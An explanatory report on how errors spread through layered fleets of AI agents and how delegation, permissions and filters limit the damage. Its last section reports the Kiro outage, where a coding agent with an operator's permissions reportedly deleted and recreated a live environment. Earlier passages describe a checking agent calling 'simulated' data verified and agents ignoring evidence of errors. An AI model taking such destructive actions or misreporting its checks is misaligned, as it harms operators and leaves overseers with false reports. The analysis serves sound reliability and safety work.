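# Escalation and coordination of control in a fleet of AI agents when one part fails

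## Fleets of agents, their layers and the ways they fail

A fleet of AI agents is a set of programs, each running on an AI model, that work at the same time and affect one another through messages, orders or shared records. Companies use fleets to write software, answer customers and keep computer systems running. People and agents share control of a fleet, which is the power to assign work, allow or forbid actions, and stop agents. How they share it matters most when an agent fails, because the others keep acting on what it wrote or waiting for work that will never arrive. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, had to deal with machines that stop responding before language models existed, and emergency services have long had rules for who takes over command.

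### Agents, fleets and layers

An agent is a program in which an AI model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. The tools may be a web search, a command line or a company's internal software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a program that only sends a fixed series of prompts to a language model does not count. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds each result back to the model as its next input. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. Words such as "plan" and "decide" describe the loop's behaviour and do not imply human-like understanding.

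Two agents form a fleet if one can affect the other's actions or information. The link may be a message, a direct call between their programs, or a file that both edit. A fleet's shared state is the set of records that several agents read and write, such as a status board, files, a database or a common memory. Several agents in a fleet are often copies of one design. Each running copy has its own context, the text available to the model at a given moment, so two copies can have different information about the same server.

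Fleets usually have layers. In the most common pattern, according to *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), an orchestrator at the top splits up the work and assigns it to workers below. Large projects add a middle layer of leads, who take orders from the orchestrator and direct their own workers. The orchestrator can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure because all the work passes through it.

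Take an online shop whose servers 13 agents keep running:

| Layer | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| People on call | 3 people | Take the decisions that agents pass up to them |
| Orchestrator | 1 agent | Splits up the work and assigns it to the leads |
| Leads | 3 agents: network, database, billing | Each directs three workers |
| Workers | 9 agents | Check, repair, restart and shut down servers |

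All 13 agents also read and write a status board, which lists every server and its condition. The shop is invented, but agents with similar jobs exist. Reid and colleagues mention Microsoft's Azure SRE agent, which responds to incidents across a company's infrastructure. They also mention a trial at the telecoms company Telstra, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

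The shop's fleet has twelve lines of command, three from the orchestrator to the leads and nine from the leads to the workers. A message sent through the chain of command from a network worker to a billing worker has to cross four of them, going up to the network lead and the orchestrator, then down to the billing lead and the worker. An entry on the status board, however, is visible to the other 12 agents at once, whether or not any agent above the writer has looked at it.

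*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models how many findings, the single facts that agents at the bottom discover, reach the top of a fleet. Each added layer multiplies that number by *Cμ*, where *C* is the chance that a finding survives one summary and *μ* is the chance that an agent understands the brief from the layer above. Logs of research agents gave *C* = 0.571, and annotated runs of multi-agent systems gave *μ* = 0.939, so *Cμ* = 0.536. Two layers therefore deliver 53.6% of the findings a single agent would, and three layers, as in the shop, deliver 0.536², or 28.7%.

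In return, the agent at the top reads far less. With *N* findings and *k* layers it takes in *N*^(1/*k*) summaries, so the orchestrator of a three-layer fleet with 1,000 findings reads only ten. That leaves fewer chances for a wrong one to enter the only context that lasts for the whole job. On these measurements, two layers are best for a session of median size and three for the largest sessions. The loss per layer is probably an overestimate, because *C* comes from only one kind of step, an agent carrying a search result into its next turn, and a result the agent had no use for counts as lost.

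There is also a practical argument for layers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. But declaring a hierarchy does not seem to be enough. When Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement.

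Layered fleets are still uncommon. Between April and June 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 501 US business leaders whose organisations were at least piloting agents, and 15% reported orchestrated multi-agent systems at scale. Rong He looked at 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found that 7.8% started a second agent and none went to a third layer.

### Tasks go down, decisions go up

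Delegation means handing a task down to another agent, with the authority needed to do it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists the tools that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, gives its model for starting a new agent, sending it input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it. The model chooses when to use them. A setting limits how many layers can form, and the harness switches the tools off at the lowest permitted layer so that agents cannot go on starting agents without end. OpenCode, another coding agent, starts helpers that build, plan or explore, and its harness fixes which tools each role may use.

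Delegating to an agent differs from calling ordinary software in three ways that matter when something breaks. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, studied 147 incidents on one platform where agents write and repair software. These agents change their environment by writing files, filling databases and installing packages. They choose these actions while they run, so no programmer can list them in advance and attach a safeguard to each. Their work also costs money whether or not anyone keeps the result.

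An agent escalates when it hands a decision up to a higher agent or to a person. (In other fields the word can mean the worsening of a conflict, but it never does here.) Suppose the database lead delegates to a worker the task of restarting any server that runs out of memory. The worker finds one that is copying customer records, and a restart might destroy the copy. If the worker asks the lead whether to go ahead, it has escalated the decision. The lead may decide or pass the question to the orchestrator, which may pass it to a person on call. If the worker only sends back a list of the servers it has restarted, it is reporting rather than escalating, because it hasn't handed up a decision.

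Either flow can break while the other still works. If orders stop coming down, workers stand idle or carry on with old instructions. If questions stop going up, a worker that meets a case outside its authority has to wait or act alone. In the shop, one company owns every agent and can in principle stop any of them, which is the simplest setting Reid and colleagues describe.

### Loud faults, silent faults and loss of contact

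Developers' reports give a rough idea of where fleets fail. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) sorted 944 closed reports from 21 software projects. The largest group, 22.0%, concerned orchestration and execution (failed handovers between agents, steps in the wrong order, and agents that loop or stop too early). Memory and state accounted for the next 14.7%. In this group, one developer wrote that a second agent often could not see what the first had stored. Because 13.2% of the reports request new features, the shares reflect what developers report and are only a loose guide to how often fleets fail.

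Whether other agents notice a failure depends on the sign it gives. A fault is loud when the agent crashes, a tool returns an error message, or a call runs past its time limit. Agents notice loud faults at similar rates, whatever the remedy. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested three kinds of fault that came with an error message and called for another try, a new plan and a reworded request, respectively. Agents detected all three at rates within a point of one another. They detected a fourth kind, which came without a message, at a rate 32 points lower.

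That fourth kind is a silent fault, an error that gives no signal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples match two conditions. The reply is well formed and carries the status code 200, which means success, but the number is wrong. The reply is also internally consistent, so no check on the reply alone can expose the error. Under such faults, unprotected agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Attaching a warning to suspect results or having a second model rate them barely changed this. When the harness withheld the suspect number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then replied that they could not determine the count.

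Most faults in fleets appear to be silent. In the tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures produced no explicit error. The models tested included the older GPT-4o-mini, so the share may well differ for current ones. Language models also make silent faults harder to spot, since they can turn an error into good prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one running system, uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases where an internal error leaks into the model's context and the model produces coherent, fitting but false text. A silent fault can also occur without any false statement. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, a checking agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so an alarm that counts errors would not have gone off, and the loop ended when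 a person killed the run.

In a loss of contact, an agent stops answering but may still be running. This failure is the hardest to tell from the others. Suppose the database lead orders a worker to add a server and hears nothing within the time limit. The order may never have arrived. The worker may have crashed before or after adding the server. It may have added the server and sent a report that was lost, or it may still be working slowly. The lead sees the same timeout in all five cases. Even if the worker is still running, it may be faulty and writing wrong entries on the status board.

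When a worker goes silent, the right response depends on why. If the order never arrived, the lead should send it again. If the worker has already added the server, a second order produces a second server. Engineers call an action idempotent when doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Shutting down a particular server is idempotent, but adding a server or refunding a customer is not, so a wrong guess about a silent worker does damage in those cases.

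Waiting longer helps only up to a point. A short time limit causes workers that are merely slow to be treated as failed, while a long one leaves a dead worker's task undone for longer. With ordinary software, an engineer can measure how long a request normally takes and set the limit a little above that. An agent decides its steps as it goes, so its normal duration is much less certain. Shaikh and colleagues list three inherited assumptions that their incidents contradicted, one of which is that slowness signals failure. Their evidence comes from a single platform, and the team that ran it also diagnosed the incidents. A regular signal from each agent to show that it is alive would not reveal every failure either, because the agent that repeated its call 54 times was alive throughout.

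Stopping the silent worker and starting a fresh one does not undo what the old worker did. In one of the incidents in *Agent Mesh*, a log kept 21 events from six successive runs of the same task, and a correct component failed its test because the test also counted events from earlier runs. The old worker may also keep running. Rehman and colleagues collected complaints that include one about a program that kept running after the receiving agent had ended its part.

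*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends addressing both problems by recording each task's identity and progress outside any worker's conversation. After an interruption or an unclear reply, the fleet should check with the service that executes the actions before resending the task. In the shop, the lead would check with the hosting service whether a new server exists. This works as long as the lead can still reach the hosting service, but a network fault that has cut off the worker may also have cut off that service.

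### One wrong entry

One of the shop's database workers is looking for servers that nobody uses. It asks a monitoring tool for servers without traffic in the past month, but the tool silently ignores part of the request and returns a list that includes four live database servers. The worker marks all four as unused on the status board. A second database worker, told to cut costs, reads the board and shuts two of them down. A network worker reads the same entry and stops sending traffic to the other two. The checkout can no longer reach customer records, and the billing workers, which see payments fail, restart the payment servers again and again. Each restart sends a burst of new requests to the remaining database servers, until these fail too and the whole shop is offline. The first worker has raised no error and has reported its task as complete, and when the three people on call open the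 status board, it still lists the four servers as unused.

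## How one agent's error spreads through a fleet

The wrong entry on the shop's status board caused damage because other agents acted on it, though they made no mistakes of their own. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of spread with a model adapted from epidemiology. The model follows a single false claim from round to round and gives a short rule for when a small error will grow. The rule misses some important cases, and what an agent can check matters as much as which agents it reads.

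### A model of spread

An agent has adopted a false claim once it asserts the claim or produces output that depends on it. The network worker that cut the traffic had adopted the claim that the servers were unused, even if it never wrote this down. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*. It depends on three quantities:

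- *A* is a table of ones and zeros that records who reads whom. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *j*'s output goes into agent *i*'s context, and 0 otherwise.
- *β* is the transmission probability, the chance that one agent holding the claim gets a given reader to adopt it within a round.
- *δ* is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it within a round because it corrects itself, runs a check or loses the claim from its context.

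The probability in the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The term before the plus sign is the probability that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The term after it is the probability that the agent did not hold the claim and now picks it up. The product over *j* is the probability that none of the agents this agent reads passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

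Suppose *β* is 0.2, *δ* is 0.3, and one database worker has adopted a false claim. The database lead holds the claim with probability 0.2 after one round and about 0.25 after two, since the worker probably still holds it and gets another chance to pass it on. If two of the lead's workers had adopted the claim, the lead's probability after one round would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The formula treats attempts to pass on the claim as independent, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model and likely to accept the same errors.

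To find out whether a small error grows, Xie and colleagues look at the early rounds, when every *s*ᵢ is close to zero. The formula then simplifies, and each round multiplies the error by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), where *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the table *A*. The error grows when this factor exceeds one, or equivalently when

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues, measures how fast the routes through a network multiply. Suppose the shop's orchestrator writes a false claim, and every agent passes on whatever it reads to its neighbours above and below it in the hierarchy. After one round the claim has taken 3 routes, one to each lead. Each lead then passes it to three workers and back to the orchestrator, which makes 12 routes after two rounds. There are 18 after three rounds and 72 after four. From the first round on, the number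 grows sixfold every two rounds, so it grows on average by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, per round. If all 13 agents read one another's output instead, each has 12 readers and the number of routes grows twelvefold every round.

### The threshold in the shop

Suppose an agent in the shop drops a false claim in three rounds out of ten, so that *δ* = 0.3. The threshold for *β* is then 0.3 divided by the spectral radius:

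| Who reads whom | *ρ*(*A*) | *β* above which a small error grows | Growth per round at *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the hierarchy, both ways | 2.45 | 0.12 | × 0.95 |
| All 13 agents read one another | 12 | 0.025 | × 1.9 |

With the same agents and the same *β* of 0.1, an error slowly dies out in the hierarchy but nearly doubles every round when every agent reads every other agent. In the hierarchy, an error that begins at the orchestrator contributes three times as much to the spread as one that begins at a worker, and an error that begins at a lead contributes about 2.4 times as much.

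The recovery rate of 0.3 is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to runs with five agents in four layouts and found recovery rates (*δ*) between 0 and 0.025. At a rate of 0.025, an error in the shop's hierarchy would grow at any *β* above about 0.01. But the "claim" in those runs was a random codeword, chosen because it is easy to trace, and an agent has no reason to correct a codeword. Two later fits, to runs from tests of a message filter, gave recovery rates of 0.08 and 0.10 for fleets without the filter.

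The comparison also assumes that *β* stays the same when an agent gains readers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove that the threshold does not depend on the number of links if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers. In the shop, an error would then grow under the same condition in both layouts. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how the agents communicate. A message on a common channel reaches every reader in full, but a reader with twelve sources may give each of them less weight.

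Xie and colleagues' own fits suggest some dilution. In their star of five agents, a hub connected to four others, the spectral radius was 2 and the fitted *β* was 0.67. When all five read one another, the radius doubled to 4 but *β* fell to 0.37, so their product, which the threshold depends on, rose only from 1.34 to 1.48. If the shop behaved the same way, giving every agent access to everyone's output would be less dangerous than the fall from 0.12 to 0.025 suggests.

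Niu and colleagues also ran a test with six copies of the model grok-4.3, with the influence of each link held fixed. One agent started with a false answer. In the next round, an average of 0.67 neighbours adopted it when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in each case, so the extra links did harm only by exposing more agents. In the runs that continued to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents with two neighbours each, and 33% with either four or five. The test is weak evidence of how easily agents believe one another, because each agent saw reliability scores for its own source and its neighbour's report, and the agents followed those scores exactly in all 420 decisions.

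In a small fleet, the chance of an outbreak rises gradually as the error's growth passes the threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak when the error reached at least seven. They measured growth as the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes the error early on. At 0.64, below the threshold of one, 4.6% of runs still had an outbreak, and at 1.20 only 19.6% did.

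Cutting links between agents to keep errors from spreading also makes mistakes harder to catch, because agents check their answers against one another's. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs a majority vote with 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. When agents pass on errors too readily, no layout gives both this accuracy and a growth factor below one.

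### When information flows only one way

The threshold rule fails for a fleet in which agents pass orders down and send nothing back up. A claim cannot return to an agent that has already passed it on, so every route ends after a few steps and the spectral radius is zero. The rule therefore implies that no error can grow in such a fleet, whatever *β* is.

An error at the top can still reach every agent once. If each agent in the shop reads the one above it a single time, a false claim from the orchestrator reaches each lead with probability *β* and each worker with probability *β*². On average, 3*β* + 9*β*² agents adopt it, which at *β* = 0.9 is about ten of the twelve agents below the orchestrator. The rule tests whether an error persists by circulating, but a single pass can be enough to cause a server shutdown.

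Xie and colleagues' experiment includes this case, a chain of five agents in which each reads only the one before it. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the threshold rule predicts decline, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents. Their full formula fits the chain closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0008, so only the threshold rule fails here. They describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

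Every agent in a chain can also add a small error of its own, which the model of a single false claim does not cover. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had agents update a record containing a number, a letter and a level over twelve steps, and added up how far the number strayed from the correct value. They compared a chain with a star, in which a judge combined four agents' proposals at each step, and a mesh, in which four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. The chain built up the largest error, 2,094 against 1,184 for the star and 1,241 for the mesh. It should have been the most stable, because a matrix that adds up influence over many steps had its smallest spectral radius for the chain.

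The proposed explanation is that each agent in a chain adopts the previous agent's small errors unchanged, while combining four proposals partly cancels their errors. Averaging four independent errors should halve the typical error, and the star and mesh arrangements cut it by 43% and 41%. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single task, so the size of these reductions may not carry over to other models or tasks.

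A model that adds up the separate routes avoids the problem with one-way flow. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run each task with and without an error and measure how strongly a change in an agent's input affects its output. They multiply these responses along each route from the error to the final answer, then add up the routes. Every run has a finite number of steps, so the sum is finite and needs no threshold. In tests with three Qwen models and six ways of arranging the agents, the predicted ranking of which set-ups suffer most had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 when the final effect was fitted directly to the initial error. The model is better at ranking set-ups than at predicting the size of the damage.

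Yu and colleagues also found that where an error enters matters more than most differences between models. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a factual error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The shop's status board resembles the shared input, because all the agents read it at once.

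### Planted errors in working fleets

Xie and colleagues tested how an ordinary error spreads through fleets of three or four agents, using six frameworks (software kits for building fleets). They gave the first agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, the error appeared in every agent's output in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89.2% of agents on average. Several of these fleets included a reviewer or quality checker, which didn't stop the error.

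In two frameworks with a hub, an error that started at the hub always reached the whole fleet, while an error that started at a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The model gives every link the same *β*, which looks wrong here because errors travelled down from the hub far more easily than up from the workers. For the shop, this suggests that a lead's mistaken order is more dangerous than a worker's mistaken report. That comparison doesn't cover a worker's entry on the status board, which doesn't have to pass through a lead.

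The 100% figure probably overstates how readily ordinary errors spread, because models are trained to follow standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in very few runs in most settings. The exception was MetaGPT, a framework that passes documents down a chain of roles, where it did so in 46.7% of runs on multi-step mathematics problems.

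Passing work from agent to agent can reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three agents took turns improving a text on subjects such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. A score for unsupported statements fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Of the individual false claims the researchers tracked, the next agent corrected or weakened 54.6% and made only 7.3% worse. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the later agents also deleted correct statements.

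The fall in the score may be partly due to the order of the models. GPT-5.3's overall average equals the average for all the first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3's equals the average for the third agents. It seems that GPT-5.3 always came first and Llama 3 always came last. If so, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra round of work and how much from the change of model.

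A language model can recognise a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but its training doesn't cover which of the shop's servers are in use. A worker that reads a wrong entry about them can therefore check it only by querying the servers.

### Loud faults stop early, silent faults travel on

How far an error travels also depends on whether the fault is loud or silent. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of calculations in which each stage needs the number from the one before. They introduced five kinds of fault through the prompts, 30 times each, and counted how often the final result was still correct. They then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a bank's loan approval.

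| Fault | Correct results, plain arithmetic | Correct results, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0% | 0% |
| Other agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

Only the failed tool gave a clear sign that something was wrong. In the arithmetic test, Claude noticed the failure and did the sum by hand, so no error reached the next stage. When an instruction was ambiguous, Claude sometimes guessed what was meant. The other faults gave no signal, and Claude calculated correctly with the wrong inputs. A weaker and a stronger Claude model showed nearly the same pattern, although the stronger one overcame conflicting results in 10% of runs.

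Retrying did not help with the silent faults. The cause was still in Claude's context, so Claude made the same error and the fault took longer to discover. A lead agent that asks its worker to redo a wrong result has the same problem if the worker still has the bad list.

Information from outside the faulty step helped. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude the correct value from the previous stage and told it to fix anomalies, it recovered from 67% of the silent faults. With the same instruction but without the correct value, it recovered from 8%, about as many as with no special treatment. The correct value is usually unavailable in a real fleet, so the 67% reflects the usefulness of a trusted record more than any skill at noticing errors.

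Chen and colleagues also measured the cascade radius, the number of later stages that one error corrupts. For silent faults, it rose from 0.93 in three-stage pipelines to 4.67 in seven-stage pipelines. For failed tools, it stayed at zero regardless of pipeline length.

Chen and colleagues point out that much of this rise follows from how the test was built. Each stage computes with the number it receives, so a wrong number makes every later result wrong. Three of the four silent faults corrupted every later stage at every length. The model's behaviour could make a difference only with the ambiguous instruction, where the radius rose from 0.7 to 3.7. A single Claude agent played all the stages, so there were no separate agents to question one another's work. The test does support the modest conclusion that adding stages does not contain a silent error when no stage has anything to check it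 against.

### Errors that nobody removes

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that arose by themselves, rather than faults planted at a point the experimenter chose. They traced the failures in 95 runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, back to the earliest fault that led to each one. The median fault appeared 18% of the way into the run and passed through five hops, the points at which an agent reused the wrong information, before the failure became visible. Commonly, a false belief in one agent's plan or notes led to a message to another agent and then to an action. Wrong decisions made with adequate information caused 42% of the failures, and facts or results that an agent had made up caused 26%.

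In 68 of the failed runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Detecting an error did not lead to its repair either. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. The agents usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon repeated the same loop in another form. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's own state from before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the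 fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

These runs were chosen because they failed, so the findings on detection look worse than they would in a fleet's everyday work. A run in which an agent noticed and removed an error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the collection. The study shows how errors survive in failed runs, but not how often agents catch them. A language model also traced the errors, and no human checked its records. In 59% of the runs where the two could be compared, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the decisive mistake that human annotators had marked.

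An error often shows up somewhere other than where it began. In 37 of 88 runs, the traced origin came before the step that human annotators had marked. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

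Yu and colleagues try to separate an agent's own fault from one it inherited. They measure how much each agent's work has deteriorated and subtract the part that deterioration in the agents it reads would explain. In runs where they had disabled one agent, this method identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, against 43% for picking the agent with the largest change. In the shop, the simpler method might single out the billing workers, whose repeated restarts are the most visible symptom, although the error began with a database worker.

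An error is harder to fix when its origin is found late, because other work already depends on it. Xie and colleagues planted an error in a software team and corrected it at different points. A correction at step 2 came after one round of work that contained the error, at step 4 after 2.9 rounds, and at step 6 after 3.9. The amount of affected work would rise with time in almost any fleet, so these results show that a late correction has more to undo, but not whether it fails more often.

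### Stopping a claim between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the agents without changing the links between them. It splits each message into single claims and keeps a graph of where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The filter passes claims that follow from confirmed ones, and if a claim contradicts a confirmed one, it returns the claim to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. If the sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, a circuit breaker drops it after a set number of attempts.

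Most of the difficulty lies with claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. In its fastest mode the filter passes them on with a mark that says they are uncertain. A middle mode checks them against outside evidence only if they come from an influential agent, such as one that combines the others' results, and the strict mode checks all of them. Tests in three frameworks gave the following averages, which include messages written to deceive the agents as well as plain errors:

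| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Strict checking uses almost three times as many tokens as the fastest mode and adds five points. The filter also helps less against plain false claims than the table suggests, because agents that reviewed their own output already kept 73% to 100% of final results clean, depending on the framework. The filter's fastest mode raised this to 94–100%.

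The filter must be able to block messages to be effective. When Xie and colleagues let it detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of results were free of the claim, against 2.2% with no filter, and this version used more tokens than any other in that comparison. This controlled result matches what Wang and colleagues saw in failed runs, where a warning that changed nothing upstream did not help.

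In the model, the filter works mainly by lowering *β*. In a fleet with a hub, *β* fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the fastest mode, and in a fleet where all the agents read one another, it fell from 0.26 to 0.05. The share of agents that held the false claim at the end dropped from 80% to 18% in the hub fleet and from 76% to 17% in the other fleet. But the fitted recovery rate *δ* was zero in both, so *βρ*(*A*) was still above it, and by the threshold rule the claim was still spreading slowly when the runs ended. In a fleet that works for days, a filter of this strength might delay a cascade without preventing it.

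The filter is weakest against errors like the shop's wrong entry, which lists four servers as unused. The claim contradicts nothing the fleet has confirmed, and it comes from an ordinary worker. The fastest and middle modes would both let it through marked as uncertain, so the result would depend on whether the worker told to cut costs takes the mark into account before shutting down a server. Only the strict mode would check the claim first. It would need a source with accurate information about the servers, because the monitoring tool that produced the wrong list would confirm the error.

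## Who commands whom, and what authority is handed down

One of the shop's workers shut down two live database servers because it had read a false entry on the status board. It could act on the entry only because its lead had passed on permission to shut down database servers along with the order to cut costs. An agent can do only the damage its permissions allow, so the way a fleet hands down authority limits the harm even from errors that no agent detects.

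### A delegation, step by step

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework for what a delegation should contain. The framework is a proposal rather than an experimental result. They argue that delegating a job requires handing over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up the work. On this view, if the database lead asks a worker to find servers that nobody uses, the lead must also give the worker authority and responsibility for that task.

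The lead agent should delegate only work whose result it can check, and split the work further if checking would be too much work or too subjective. It can check the result of "List the servers with no connections in the past 30 days, with the log for each", but not of "Cut database costs", because a lower bill does not show whether the right servers were removed. Vague orders cause trouble even when no agent is faulty. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, an article on Anthropic's research system of a lead agent and several helpers, describes helpers that duplicated one another's work when the lead gave them no clear goals and boundaries.

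To list idle servers, the worker needs permission only to read connection logs. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of the task, in some cases after a person has approved it.

The lead also sets limits on time, money and freedom of action. It may fix every step or let the worker choose its own sub-goals and delegate parts of the work. Tomašev and colleagues treat the right to delegate further as a separate permission, since an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging which other agents to trust. The limits should be tightest for actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database.

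Before the work begins, the lead and the worker agree on what the worker will report and how often. The lead may inspect only the final list or follow each step as it happens. The orchestrator cannot follow every step of all nine workers, so in the proposed scheme each lead checks its own workers and sends up a signed summary, and the orchestrator checks how well each lead checks. A signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true, so the false list of unused servers could have carried a valid signature.

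Under the proposal, responsibility runs up the chain, so a lead answers to the orchestrator for the whole task and cannot excuse itself by blaming a worker. A person or a company must be responsible at the top. In a long chain, that person may be several steps away from an action that nobody at the top foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. They also warn against placing a person in the chain who has no real control and serves only to take the blame.

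For short, unimportant tasks with little uncertainty, these checks may take more effort than the tasks are worth. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent should skip them in such cases.

### Why authority should shrink and be checked again

If every agent in the shop held the orchestrator's permissions, a fault in any one of the 13 could shut down every server. To prevent this, each agent passes on only part of its permissions. The database lead can manage database servers but not payment servers, and its worker can read the database servers' logs but not stop the servers. Agents at the bottom of the fleet then have the fewest permissions, which limits the damage their errors can do.

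A token can enforce this without relying on the agents' good behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues propose a design based on macaroons, a kind of access token published in 2014. The lead takes its own token and adds a condition, such as "read only". The software computes a new signature from the old one and the condition, and the worker receives the token with only the new signature. The worker can add further conditions before passing the token on, but it cannot remove the lead's condition because it never receives the earlier signature.

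According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, currently gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. They add that A2A, a common standard for messages between agents, lets a task count as complete without any check on the result.

Even a narrow permission can become out of date. Suppose the lead allows a worker at nine o'clock to shut down server 12 because it is idle, and at half past nine a new service starts to use it. The permission is still valid, but the reason for it no longer holds. At the moment of the shutdown, the hosting service should therefore check again whether anyone has withdrawn the token, whether the token covers server 12, and whether the server is still idle. It should use the server's live connections to check that the server is idle, because the status board may be wrong. In the shop, this check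 would have shown that the two servers were busy and prevented the shutdown.

Permissions can also fail when an agent uses its own authority on behalf of one that lacks it. Engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a case that the programmer Norman Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no access to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

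An agent can make the same mistake. For example, a network worker has no right to stop databases, so it sends a database worker the message "server 12 is retired, please remove it". The database worker has that right and removes the server. The hosting service allows this because the permission is valid. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with the hostile version, in which an outsider plants text that tricks an agent into misusing its credentials. Language models are prone to this because they receive both orders and information as text.

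The usual defence is to make each request carry the authority of whoever first made it. The database worker would then present the network worker's token to the hosting service, and the shutdown would fail. The status board has no such protection. Anyone who is allowed to write "unused" on it can in effect order a shutdown, because another agent with permission to shut things down will act on that entry.

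### The Kiro outage

A dispute at Amazon shows how hard it can be to agree on who was at fault when an agent has too much authority. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, a coding agent from the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), change a live system, and a 13-hour disruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

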